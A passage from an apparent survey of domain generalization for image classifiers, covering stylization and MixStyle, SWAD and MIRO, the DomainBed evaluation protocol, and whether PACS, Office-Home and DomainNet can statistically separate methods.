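The fraction removes each channel's mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the rest of the formula applies those of y. A decoder network then turns the altered channels back into a picture.

In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) used AdaIN to restyle training images. Each time a training image came up, it had a 10% chance of being replaced by a restyled version with the same label. They tried three sources of style: a separate collection of paintings, the other training domains, and other images in the same domain. Otherwise, they used ordinary ERM with common adjustments such as flipping and changing colours.

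They expected this to help because image networks tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. If a dog's texture keeps changing while its label stays the same, texture becomes a poor cue. Their results on sketches fit that idea, with accuracy rising from 65.7% with unaltered training images to 71.9% with flipping, cropping and colour changes, and to 78.9% when stylization from paintings was added.

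To check the explanation, Somavarapu and colleagues made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a house with the texture of dog fur. Among predictions that matched either the shape or the texture, 5% matched the shape for the plainly trained network and 29% for the one trained with stylization, so even the stylized network predicted the texture's class more often. A new classifier trained on the stylized network's features could identify the texture 99% of the time, so those features still held nearly all the texture information. They suggest that the network's last layer had learned to ignore some of it. They also report that accuracy rose with reliance on shape, although they compared only three networks.

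The best source of style depended on the target. For held-out sketches, borrowing styles only from cartoons gave 79.6%, compared with 74.0% for photos and 74.5% for paintings. For held-out paintings, photos were the best single source. Cartoons may help with sketches because both have clear outlines and flat areas. If so, part of the benefit comes from a training domain that already resembles the test domain.

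The separate paintings may make the test unfair when the art domain is held out, because they show the network the style it will be tested on. Somavarapu and colleagues recognized this and offered the version that borrows styles only from the training domains. However, they used an AdaIN network that its developers had already trained with the same collection of paintings as examples of style. When they retrained that network without the held-out style, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.3% on art and from 79.9% to 77.6% on sketches, but rose slightly on cartoons. They describe the results as similar, though the average fell by about one point.

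MixStyle does the same kind of thing without producing any pictures. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, mix the channel statistics of two training images inside the classifier itself. For images x and x̃, usually from different domains, they compute

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde{x}), \qquad \beta_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde{x})$$

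$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x) = \gamma_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta_{\mathrm{mix}}$$

Suppose one channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a photo of a horse, and 0.5 and 0.2 for a cartoon. With λ = 0.7, the mixed mean is 1.55 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.76. A position in the photo with a value of 3, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1.55 + 0.76 = 2.31. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the pattern of high and low values is the same, and the label stays "horse".

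Zhou and colleagues drew λ at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so one image's style usually dominates. They applied MixStyle to half of the training batches and turned it off during testing. The method needs only a few extra lines of code.

The position of MixStyle in the network matters. Using it after each of the first three blocks of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, raised accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 82.8%, without using domain labels to choose which images to mix. Also using it after the fourth and last block lowered accuracy to 75.6%, below plain training. Plots of the channel statistics suggest that this is because they group images by domain in the first three blocks but by class in the last, so mixing them there blurs the difference between classes such as dogs and horses.

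The table gives the reported PACS scores. Each column shows accuracy on a held-out domain. MixStyle here uses domain labels, and stylization takes styles from the other training domains.

| Method | Network | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | AlexNet | 63.3 | 63.1 | 87.7 | 54.1 | 67.1 |
| Low-rank network (Li and colleagues) | AlexNet | 62.9 | 67.0 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 69.2 |
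| Plain training (Zhou and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| MixStyle (Zhou and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| Stylization (Somavarapu and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 96.3 | 79.9 | 84.6 |

Somavarapu and colleagues report their largest gain over earlier methods on sketches. MixStyle gained 6.7 points on sketches, 7.1 on paintings and only 0.1 on photos. The stylization row comes from a different training set-up, so stylization's lead over MixStyle may not come from the method. Gains over a researcher's own baseline also tend to shrink once every method gets the same tuning.

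### How a definition became a remedy

Zhou and colleagues say they based MixStyle on the observation that "visual domain is closely related to image style". Their first evidence is a plot of channel statistics in which photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches form separate groups. The images come from PACS, whose domains differ in style because Li and colleagues designed them that way. If domains are styles and channel statistics capture style, then randomizing those statistics is the obvious way to prepare a model for a new domain.

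That reasoning is sound for PACS, but a good PACS score cannot show that domains in other datasets differ in the same way. VLCS offers a first check because its domains are all photos. With AlexNet on both datasets, Somavarapu and colleagues' stylization beat the best earlier method by 1.9 points on PACS. On VLCS, it scored about the same as the best earlier method, 73.8% against 73.9%.

MixStyle also works beyond art. Zhou and colleagues tested it on recognizing the same person in pictures from different security cameras, using two collections. When they trained on the first collection and tested on the second, MixStyle raised the main score, mean average precision, from 19.3 to 23.8. Cameras differ in colour and contrast, and channel statistics capture some of that. In the same test, blanking out random parts of the training images lowered the score to 14.3, so not every way of adding variety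 helps.

Both methods assume that the label stays the same when the colours, textures and contrast change. This assumption is safe for the seven PACS classes, whose outlines are easy to tell apart. Zebras would be harder, because they differ from horses largely in their stripes, which restyling can blur or remove. Likewise, a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones needs colour.

The methods also leave much of the image unchanged. Restyling a photo of a giraffe on grass gives a painted giraffe on painted grass, seen from the same angle. *PAPT++* motivates its own approach with a related criticism, that changing feature statistics may not cover shifts in background and viewpoint.

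### Staying near a good solution

Junbum Cha and colleagues introduced SWAD in 2021 and MIRO in 2022. Both methods start from ordinary training on the pooled images, and neither depends on the domains being different styles.

SWAD stands for stochastic weight averaging densely. Training moves a network's weights in small steps towards a low loss. A minimum is called sharp if the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from it, and flat if the loss rises gently. For example, with a single weight w, the losses w² and 25w² are both lowest at w = 0, but at w = 0.2 the first is 0.04 and the second is 1.

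The argument for flat minima is that a new domain's loss is lowest at different weights. The best weights for photos, paintings and cartoons will be slightly off for sketches, but in a flat region this raises the loss only a little. The argument is weaker when the new domain is very different, because its best weights may be far away.

SWAD looks for the middle of a flat region by averaging the weights from many steps of a single training run:

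$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e}\theta_t$$

θₜ is the set of weights after step t. The averaging starts at step s, when the loss on held-back images from the training domains stops improving, and ends at step e, when that loss has clearly risen. Earlier forms of weight averaging saved the weights only occasionally. SWAD saves them after every step within this window, partly because networks soon overfit on datasets of this size. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to classify an image than before.

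MIRO is instead designed to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. Ideally, it would train the network's features to share as much information as possible (measured as mutual information) with those of an "oracle" network that works well in every domain. No such oracle is available, so MIRO uses a frozen copy of the pretrained network in its place.

Written for individual features, the training loss becomes

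$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda \sum_k \left[\log s_k^2 + \frac{\big(z^0_k - m_k(z)\big)^2}{s_k^2}\right]$$

Here z is the list of features that the network now computes for an image, and z⁰ₖ is the k-th feature that the frozen copy computes for the same image. The function mₖ(z) is a simple learned prediction of z⁰ₖ from z. A bad prediction means that fine-tuning has destroyed information, and the penalty rises. The learned number s²ₖ sets how strictly this applies to each feature. A large s²ₖ reduces the penalty for errors in feature k but increases the logarithm term, so the network cannot avoid the penalty by making every s²ₖ large.

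Linear probing would make this penalty very small by freezing the features, whereas MIRO lets them change somewhat. MIRO's success depends on whether the pretrained features already suit the new domain, which is more plausible for a network trained on drawings than for one trained only on photos.

MIRO uses a penalty to keep the mutual information with the oracle high. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) wrongly describes MIRO as minimizing it.

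### What researchers test on these datasets now

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet have remained standard tests while methods have changed. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) lists all three among "five standard DG datasets", along with VLCS and Terra Incognita. Its method is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer estimates how much each weight's update lowers the loss on new images as well as on the training images, and it rescales the updates so that a few weights do not dominate.

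Cheng and colleagues test on the same five datasets, but they start from CLIP. Instead of a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a horse", they use prompt tuning, which replaces the words before the class name with lists of numbers that training can adjust:

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_L, \mathrm{class}_k]$$

The text part of CLIP turns this prompt into a vector wₖ for class k, and the image part turns a picture into a vector z. The probability of each class depends on how well the two match:

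$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\langle z, w_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle z, w_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

The angle brackets measure similarity, and τ controls how much weight the model gives the best match. Training changes only the prompt and keeps CLIP's weights frozen, which limits forgetting. MIRO also aims to limit forgetting.

Cheng and colleagues also ask a language model to describe each class and to separate the parts of the description that should hold in every domain from those that should not. For a horse, this means separating overall shape and body structure from colour and background. They use these descriptions to guide the training of further prompts for the image part of the model. In a later stage, they use prompts to imitate new styles by changing the mean and variance of each feature channel, choosing changes on which the current model performs poorly. This simulates a new domain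 in much the same way as MixStyle, even though the model was trained on a vast number of web images.

Other recent work makes the task harder by training on a single domain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, use PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which they arrange in order of increasing difficulty. They transform training images in ways that raise the classifier's loss without moving the image's features too far. They also adjust the size of the training steps using the Lyapunov exponent, which measures whether a small change to the weights grows or dies out as training continues:

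$$\mathrm{LE} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert\delta\theta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta\theta_0\rVert}$$

Here δθ₀ is the initial change and δθₜ is what it has become after t steps. A positive exponent means that the change grows. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value slightly below zero, where training is stable but still explores widely, and they reduce the step size whenever the exponent rises. With a ResNet-18, they report 69.5% on PACS, compared with 57.8% for ERM. On Office-Home they report 54.4%, compared with 43.6% for ERM and 50.7% for MixStyle. On DomainNet, training on "real" images and testing on the other five domains, their method averaged 28.2%, one point above the next best.

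*PAPT++* also starts from one domain but creates new training images with a text-to-image diffusion model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The current classifier guides the generator towards pictures it is likely to get wrong, while reference images keep each picture true to its class. The classifier then trains on the new pictures, and the cycle repeats. The new pictures can differ in background and viewpoint as well as style. But a generator trained on web images may already be able to produce sketches and cartoons, so the pictures it adds may not be so new in kind.

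Researchers often introduce these methods with examples that have little to do with art. Zhang and colleagues mention a classifier trained on photos from a good digital camera that has trouble with smartphone photos because of differences in resolution and noise. None of their three test datasets has a domain defined by resolution or noise.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, call PACS and Office-Home "real-world benchmarks". The label makes sense in comparison with Colored MNIST, an artificially coloured set of digits that they also test on, since people really did take the photos and draw the sketches. But "real-world" can also suggest conditions that a working system would meet, and Li and colleagues describe no deployed system that had to recognize sketched giraffes after learning from photos, paintings and cartoons.

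## How is a method scored, and does any beat plain training?

Li and colleagues measured the gain from their low-rank network against a baseline they trained themselves, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for MixStyle with a different network and settings. Their figures therefore can't show which method is better, or whether either would still beat plain training tuned just as carefully. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried to find out by running nine methods under the same conditions.

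### Published scores before 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles and collected the published scores of more than thirty methods. On PACS, the average score rose from 69.2% for the low-rank network in 2017 to 84.5% for the best method of 2019. Researchers also changed networks over those years. Yu and colleagues trace the usual choice from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to ResNet-50. In the experiments described in the previous section, plain training scored 12.4 points higher with ResNet-18 than with AlexNet, so a newer network alone could account for most of the 15.3-point rise.

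On PACS, thirteen of the listed methods average 75.2% or less, eight average 80.5% or more, and none falls in between. The lower group scores at most 91% on photos, and the upper group at least 94%. Plain training scored about eight points higher on photos with ResNet-18 than with AlexNet, so the gap probably comes from the change of network.

Researchers also differed in how they used the data. Rotated MNIST, for example, consists of handwritten digits rotated by six angles, with each angle as a domain. The usual version has the same 1,000 digits in every domain, so a classifier is tested on digits it has already seen at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data.

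The least visible difference was in how researchers tuned hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Some researchers chose them by their own rules, which nobody had studied much, and others didn't explain how they chose them. Readers could not rule out that a team had tuned its method on the test domain.

### The DomainBed protocol

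DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote for their comparison, trains and tests every method in the same way. The first release covered PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS, Terra Incognita and the two digit datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. It included ERM, CORAL, DANN and six other methods:

- C-DANN is a version of DANN that aligns the domains' features separately for each class.
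- MMD also makes the domains' features more alike, using a different measure of distance from CORAL's.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features for which the same last layer works best in every training domain.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the training domains with the largest errors.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with their labels blended too.
- MLDG practises during training by learning from some of the training domains and testing itself on the others.

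To score one of these methods on PACS with sketches held out, the software goes through five steps:

1. It splits each domain at random into two parts, with 80% of the images in one and 20% in the other.
2. It draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. For each combination, it fine-tunes an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the larger parts of the photos, paintings and cartoons.
4. It picks one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measures that network's accuracy on the larger part of the sketches.
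5. It repeats everything twice more with new random choices, then reports the average of the three results and its standard error, an estimate of how far chance could have shifted the average.

Testing one method on PACS this way means training 240 networks (four test domains, 20 hyperparameter combinations, three repetitions), and one of the selection rules requires more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for the whole study. Many researchers had repeated only the final training run with different random starting points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the hyperparameter search, since luck in the search can make one method beat another.

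DomainBed randomly alters the training images in the same ways for every method. It crops and flips them, changes their colours, and turns one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features, since a classifier can't rely on something that keeps changing. On PACS, this removes some of the colour differences between photos and sketches, so their ERM already does a little of what stylization does.

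### Three ways to choose the settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is part of the learning problem, and that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They compared three such rules.

Training-domain validation uses the smaller part of each training domain, which the networks have not seen. When sketches are the test domain, the researcher pools the unseen photos, paintings and cartoons and keeps the network that classifies them best. This works if the settings that suit those three styles also suit sketches.

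Domain cross-validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, holds out each training domain in turn. For every combination of hyperparameters, it trains a network on the other training domains and tests it on the held-out one. The final network is then trained on all the training domains with the combination that scored best on average. This assumes that styles are samples from a larger population, so settings that work on held-out cartoons should also work on unseen sketches.

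Oracle selection uses the smaller part of the sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of how much a better choice of settings could raise accuracy. They checked each method's accuracy on the sketches only 20 times, once for each combination of settings at the end of training. Without such a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain.

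Suppose setting A gets 97% on the held-back training images and setting B gets 96%. When each training style is left out in turn, A averages 80% on the missing style and B averages 82%. On sketches, the test style, A gets 74% and B gets 79%. Training-domain validation would choose A, while leave-one-domain-out and test-domain validation would choose B.

The table gives ERM's accuracy under each rule, followed by the highest accuracy among the other eight methods.

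| Rule | PACS: ERM | PACS: best other | Office-Home: ERM | Office-Home: best other | DomainNet: ERM | DomainNet: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.7 | 86.0 (CORAL) | 67.5 | 69.0 (Mixup) | 41.2 | 41.8 (CORAL, MLDG) |
| Domain cross-validation | 83.3 | 84.0 (DANN) | 67.3 | 68.6 (CORAL) | 40.8 | 42.1 (MLDG) |
| Oracle selection | 87.1 | 87.2 (GroupDRO) | 67.1 | 68.6 (CORAL) | 41.6 | 42.5 (MLDG) |

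On PACS, ERM's score varies by up to 3.8 points depending on the model-selection rule, while no other method beats ERM by more than 0.7 points under the same rule. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domains and compared it with an ERM baseline tuned on the training domains could report a gain of 1.4 points even if the method was no better than ERM.

The selection rule matters much less on Office-Home and DomainNet. On Office-Home, ERM scores slightly lower with oracle selection than with training-domain validation, though the difference is within the margin of error. Selecting on the test domain doesn't always help under these limits, partly because oracle selection doesn't allow early stopping.

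Domain cross-validation did worse than training-domain validation on several datasets, even though it seems to resemble the real test most closely. One possible reason is that on PACS it scores each combination using networks trained on two styles, while the final network trains on three.

### How ERM compared with the other methods

With training-domain validation, ERM beat the best published averages on both PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). That comparison is unfair to the older methods, since most researchers had used a smaller network, ResNet-18, on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ERM's scores to the larger network, the altered images and careful tuning, and say older methods might improve with the same changes.

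The fairer comparison is between the nine methods inside DomainBed. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and CORAL, the best method, 67.2%. Some methods trailed ERM by much more than one point on DomainNet, where GroupDRO got 33.7% and IRM 35.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM.

A later edition of DomainBed, using the same rule, gives ERM 85.5% on PACS, 66.5% on Office-Home and 40.9% on DomainNet. The changes from the first edition are small, but they widen CORAL's lead over ERM from 0.3 to 0.7 points on PACS and from 1.1 to 2.2 on Office-Home. Its lead on DomainNet stays at 0.6. The Office-Home lead is several times the reported standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The claim that nothing beats ERM holds for the average over the seven datasets, which include two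 sets of digits, but CORAL has a small and fairly steady advantage on the style datasets.

A low score in DomainBed may also reflect the range of hyperparameters it searches. MMD got 39.4% on DomainNet in the first edition and 23.4% in the later one, with a margin of ±9.5 points, which suggests that some of its training runs failed. When Yu and colleagues ran MMD, the training loss would not fall until they lowered the range for the penalty's weight by a factor of ten. With the new range, and different pretrained weights for every method, MMD equalled ERM at 39.3%.

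The same problem could affect any method with extra hyperparameters, because 20 random draws cover a larger search space more thinly. Equal numbers of trials therefore favour ERM somewhat, although anyone who uses a method with more hyperparameters does have to tune them.

### What validation on the training domains can miss

Training-domain validation is the most common of the three rules, and Colored MNIST shows how it can go wrong. A quarter of the dataset's labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that relies on a digit's shape can be right only about 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in two of the domains, and the relation is reversed in the third. When the third domain is held out, a classifier that relies on colour does best on the validation images, which come from the first two domains, but fails on the third.

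With training-domain validation, both ERM and IRM got about 10% on this domain, where guessing would get 50%. With oracle selection, ERM got 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. The search produced IRM networks that relied much less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found that validation error poorly predicts test error on PACS too. Across many checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) of their own method, the error on held-back images from the training domains stayed between about 2% and 5%, while the error on the held-out domain ranged from 2% to 34%. The test error was about 3% when photos were held out, and between 15% and 30% for most checkpoints when sketches were held out. Even with the same domain held out, checkpoints with equal validation errors could differ by about 20 points in test error.

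Jalaldoust and Bareinboim measured this for a single method, and their checkpoints probably include some that no sensible researcher would use. On average, choosing without test data loses much less accuracy, since oracle selection raised ERM's score on PACS by only 1.4 points. But when nearly every candidate gets at least 95% on the validation images, small differences between them are a poor guide to accuracy on sketches, so the choice between two good candidates is largely a matter of chance.

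Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a proposal to choose hyperparameters on a different dataset, which would help only if the two datasets were related. Yu and colleagues kept training-domain validation for their comparisons because it doesn't leak test data, but they doubt it is the best guide.

### Selecting on several test domains at once

DomainBed makes it harder to tune on the test domain but cannot prevent it. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher could use earlier test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters, then run the standard search inside that range. They also object that the protocol allows one set of hyperparameters for sketches and another for paintings, whereas a deployed system would have to use the same set for all images.

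They proposed testing each network on several domains at once. If a_k(h) is the accuracy on test domain k with hyperparameters h, then for K test domains

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_h a_k(h)$$

The left side is the best average a single set of hyperparameters can reach. The right side is the average when oracle selection uses the best set for each domain. The oracle's advantage therefore cannot increase as K grows, but the experiment was needed to learn how much it shrinks.

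Yu and colleagues divided DomainNet's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped them. They chose hyperparameters first by training-domain validation, then by oracle selection, which uses accuracy on one, two or all three of the test domains. The table shows the average accuracy over the three test domains.

| Test domains | Training-domain validation | Oracle, one domain at a time | Oracle, two at once | Oracle, three at once |
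|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94 | 40.76 | 40.51 | 40.47 |
| Clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64 | 41.71 | 41.69 | 41.68 |

In the first group, the oracle's advantage over validation fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points, a drop of 35%. In the second, it fell from 0.07 to 0.04 points, which Yu and colleagues calculate as 38%. They conclude that using several test domains greatly reduces the leak.

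The percentages overstate the effect, especially in the second group, where the oracle had almost no advantage to begin with. In the first group, most of the drop comes from the quickdraw doodles. An oracle that had to suit all three domains scored 10.81% on them, below the 11.09% from ordinary validation. On real photos, its advantage stayed at about 1.8 points. The results were clearer on NICO++, a dataset of photos with domains such as "autumn" and "dim", where the advantage fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points in one group and from 0.49 to 0.10 in the other.

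The remedy also needs many domains. Holding out two of the four styles in PACS or Office-Home would leave only two for training, so Yu and colleagues kept the leave-one-domain-out score for those datasets. On DomainNet, they held out pairs of domains, such as real photos and sketches.

### Methods that did better than ERM

DomainBed gave researchers a strong ERM baseline for testing new methods, and some of those methods beat it. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, has the largest lead on the style datasets among the methods in the table below. The scores come from the comparison by Yu and colleagues, except those for CRO (causal robust optimization), the method of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim.

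| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 68.7 | 41.5 |
| CRO | 84.6 | 69.3 | not reported |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 70.6 | 46.5 |

SWAD beats ERM by 2.6 points on PACS, 4.1 on Office-Home and 5.6 on DomainNet. Some of the DomainNet gain may come from longer training. The SWAD runs on that dataset lasted 15,000 steps, and Yu and colleagues observed that the training loss was still falling at 5,000 steps, DomainBed's usual number.

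Yu and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran ten methods themselves, training each for the same number of steps and using different pretrained weights from the usual ones. SWAD came first again. It beat ERM on DomainNet by 3.6 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.2 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. On PACS, it led by 2.1 and 2.3 points, respectively.

The success of SWAD supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz as much as it contradicts them. SWAD fits their demand that a method should come with its own selection rule, because it uses the loss on held-back training images to choose which steps' weights to average. It also ignores which domain each image came from, so it is closer to an improved ERM than to a method such as CORAL or DANN. *SWAD* (2021) reports that the method also helps on new images from the training domains, and suggests that flat minima improve generalization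 more broadly.

That leaves open whether knowing the domains helps. *SWAD* offers some evidence that it does, since its method worked better combined with existing domain generalization methods than alone.

CRO uses the differences between training domains to construct many hypothetical target domains, then trains the last layer of a network against the worst of them. It beats ERM by 2.8 points on Office-Home but trails it by 0.9 points on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute this to the method's assumption that the relation between an object and its label stays the same once certain hidden factors are known. They argue that this assumption fits Office-Home better than PACS, where an outline that is recognizable in a sketch might look like something else in a photo.

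When Colored MNIST's reversed domain is held out, the assumption holds by design, and CRO scored 76.0% with training-domain validation while all fourteen comparison methods stayed near 10%. Its lead on Office-Home is less certain because Jalaldoust and Bareinboim started from weights pretrained with AugMix, a way of altering training images, and copied the other methods' scores from DomainBed. The starting weights may explain part of that lead.

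### Changing the training domains

When sketches are held out of PACS, the other three styles can be combined into seven different training sets, from photos alone to all three styles together. The leave-one-domain-out score includes only the training set with all three. For DomainNet, it includes six of the 186 possible pairings of a training set and a test domain.

In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) argue that a score from so few combinations is unreliable. They propose a "dynamic evaluation" that adds two tests. The swap test changes the training domains but not their number, and checks whether one method still beats another. The "Domain +" test adds training domains and checks whether accuracy on the test domain rises. The new domains should differ clearly from the test domain, because a method that copes with shifts should learn something even from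 those.

Zhang and colleagues ran 18 methods from DomainBed on DomainNet and on a new dataset of Chinese characters. The new dataset's training images show printed characters in three groups of fonts (standard, distorted and similar to handwriting), and its test images show characters handwritten by 720 people. When they trained on two of the groups and changed which two, the ranking of the methods often reversed. Adding the fonts similar to handwriting helped every method, but adding either of the other groups lowered the accuracy of some methods, including ERM.

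The comparison with plain training (ERM) also came out differently on this dataset. With 100 characters and all three groups of fonts, ERM got 60.6%, CORAL 71.6% and IB-ERM, which adds an information-theoretic penalty to ERM, 77.3%. DANN got only 38.5%. With 1,000 characters, though, CORAL got 59.7% and ERM 63.7%. Preparing the images mattered more than the choice of method. Converting the scans and the printed characters to pure black and white had raised ERM's accuracy from 16.4% to 60.6%, because the grey tones of real ink differ from those of printed fonts.

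The objection is weaker for DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues tested only on its sketches, and some methods lost accuracy with more training domains. But the order of the methods was mostly stable in the swap test, and CORAL was one of two methods that kept their advantage throughout. Zhang and colleagues did not run either test on PACS or Office-Home, so it is unknown how often a different set of training styles would change the winner on those datasets.

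## Are the datasets large and clean enough to tell methods apart?

Methods compared on PACS often differ in accuracy by a percentage point or less. Whether such a small difference is meaningful depends on the number of test pictures, random variation between training runs, the number of domains and how many labels are correct. More pictures would address only some of these factors.

### How many pictures there are

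The domains of PACS range from 1,670 photos to 3,929 sketches, and the seven classes within a domain vary even more in size, from 80 sketches of houses to 816 of horses. Accuracy on a domain counts every picture equally, so a classifier could get every sketched house wrong and lose only two points on sketches, or half a point on the PACS average.

Office-Home has 15,588 images in 65 classes and four domains, or about 60 per class in each domain. Venkateswara and colleagues report an average of about 70 images per class and a maximum of 99, which must also be per domain, although that average doesn't match. The smallest class has 39 images in Clipart, 38 in Product, 23 in Real-World and 15 in Art. DomainBed tests on 80% of a held-out domain, which leaves about 12 images of the smallest Art class, so each mistake lowers accuracy on that class by about eight points.

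DomainNet is much larger, but its images are no more evenly spread across classes. Peng and colleagues report an average of 141 images per class in clipart, 154 in infograph, 204 in sketch, 219 in painting and 508 in real. Each class also has exactly 500 doodles. The painting domain has 10 pictures of floor lamps and 901 of snowmen.

The number of classes matters too. Peng and colleagues trained several domain adaptation methods on four pairs of domains while raising the number of classes from 20 to 345. Every method did well with few classes and much worse with many. Self-Ensembling was good with few classes but unsuited to large numbers of them. A ranking of methods on PACS, which has seven classes, may therefore not hold for a task with hundreds.

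### Sampling error and luck in training

If a classifier gets a share *a* of *n* test pictures right, and the pictures are a random sample of all those that someone could have collected, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Measured accuracy falls within about two standard errors of the true accuracy 95% of the time. In the ERM results from Yu and colleagues, accuracy was 97.4% on photos and 77.1% on sketches. If all 1,670 photos and 3,929 sketches are used for testing, the margins are ±0.8 points for photos and ±1.3 for sketches. The photo margin is smaller despite the smaller sample because measured accuracy varies less near 100%. Testing on only 80% of the images widens the margins to ±0.9 and ±1.5.

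The same calculation for whole datasets gives the following margins, using ERM's accuracy on each domain.

| | Images per domain | Images of one class in one domain | Sampling margin of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 1,670 to 3,929 | 80 to 816 | about ±0.7 |
| Office-Home | about 3,900 on average | 15 to 99 | about ±0.75 |
| DomainNet | 48,129 to 172,947 | for example 10 (floor lamp paintings) and 901 (snowman paintings) | about ±0.1 |

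These margins are for one method by itself. Two methods tested on the same pictures share much of the luck, because a hard sketch is usually hard for both. What counts then is the pictures on which they disagree. If method A alone is right on *b* pictures and method B alone is right on *c*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

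Suppose methods A and B disagree on 393 sketches, a tenth of the total, and A is right on 216 of them and B on 177. A's accuracy is then one point higher, with a margin of error of ±1.0 points, so even a fair comparison on the largest domain in PACS can barely detect a one-point gain.

Randomness in training also makes scores vary, and testing on more images would not reduce this variation. Each run starts from a different random seed, which changes the order of the images and the starting weights of the last layer, and DomainBed also redraws the hyperparameters. Yu and colleagues report ±2.5 points for ERM on sketches, but don't say whether this is the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error of their average. Either way, it is nearly four times the standard error from sampling the test sketches, which is 0.7 points.

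### What it takes to believe a gain of 0.8 points

In Yu and colleagues' table of published DomainBed results, SagNet, a method meant to make a network rely less on style, averages 86.3% on PACS and ERM averages 85.5%, each with a standard error of 0.2. The gap of 0.8 points is 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28.

SagNet's gain is almost exactly at the threshold for the conventional 5% test. A gain of twice its standard error is usually enough to pass, but DomainBed repeats each experiment only three times, and a standard error estimated from three results is unreliable. The gain therefore has to be about 2.8 times its standard error.

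SagNet is also one of nine methods that the table compares with ERM. If none of the nine really differed from ERM, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck. Correcting for all nine comparisons raises the required gain to about 1.5 points, and on PACS only SWAD, with a gain of 2.6 points, exceeds that.

More repetitions would help. A common rule of thumb for the number needed per method, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ, is

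$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the PACS average from one repetition to the next. DomainBed's standard error of 0.2 implies a σ of about 0.35, and then three repetitions are enough. Yu and colleagues' own ERM runs averaged 85.3 ± 0.6. If the 0.6 is a standard deviation, the answer is nine repetitions, and if it is a standard error from three runs, about 27. Under DomainBed's rules one repetition on PACS takes 80 networks, so the cost for a single method could be anywhere from 240 networks to more than 2,000.

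If the whole gain came from sketches, it would be 3.2 points there, which is not much more than ERM's ±2.5 on sketches.

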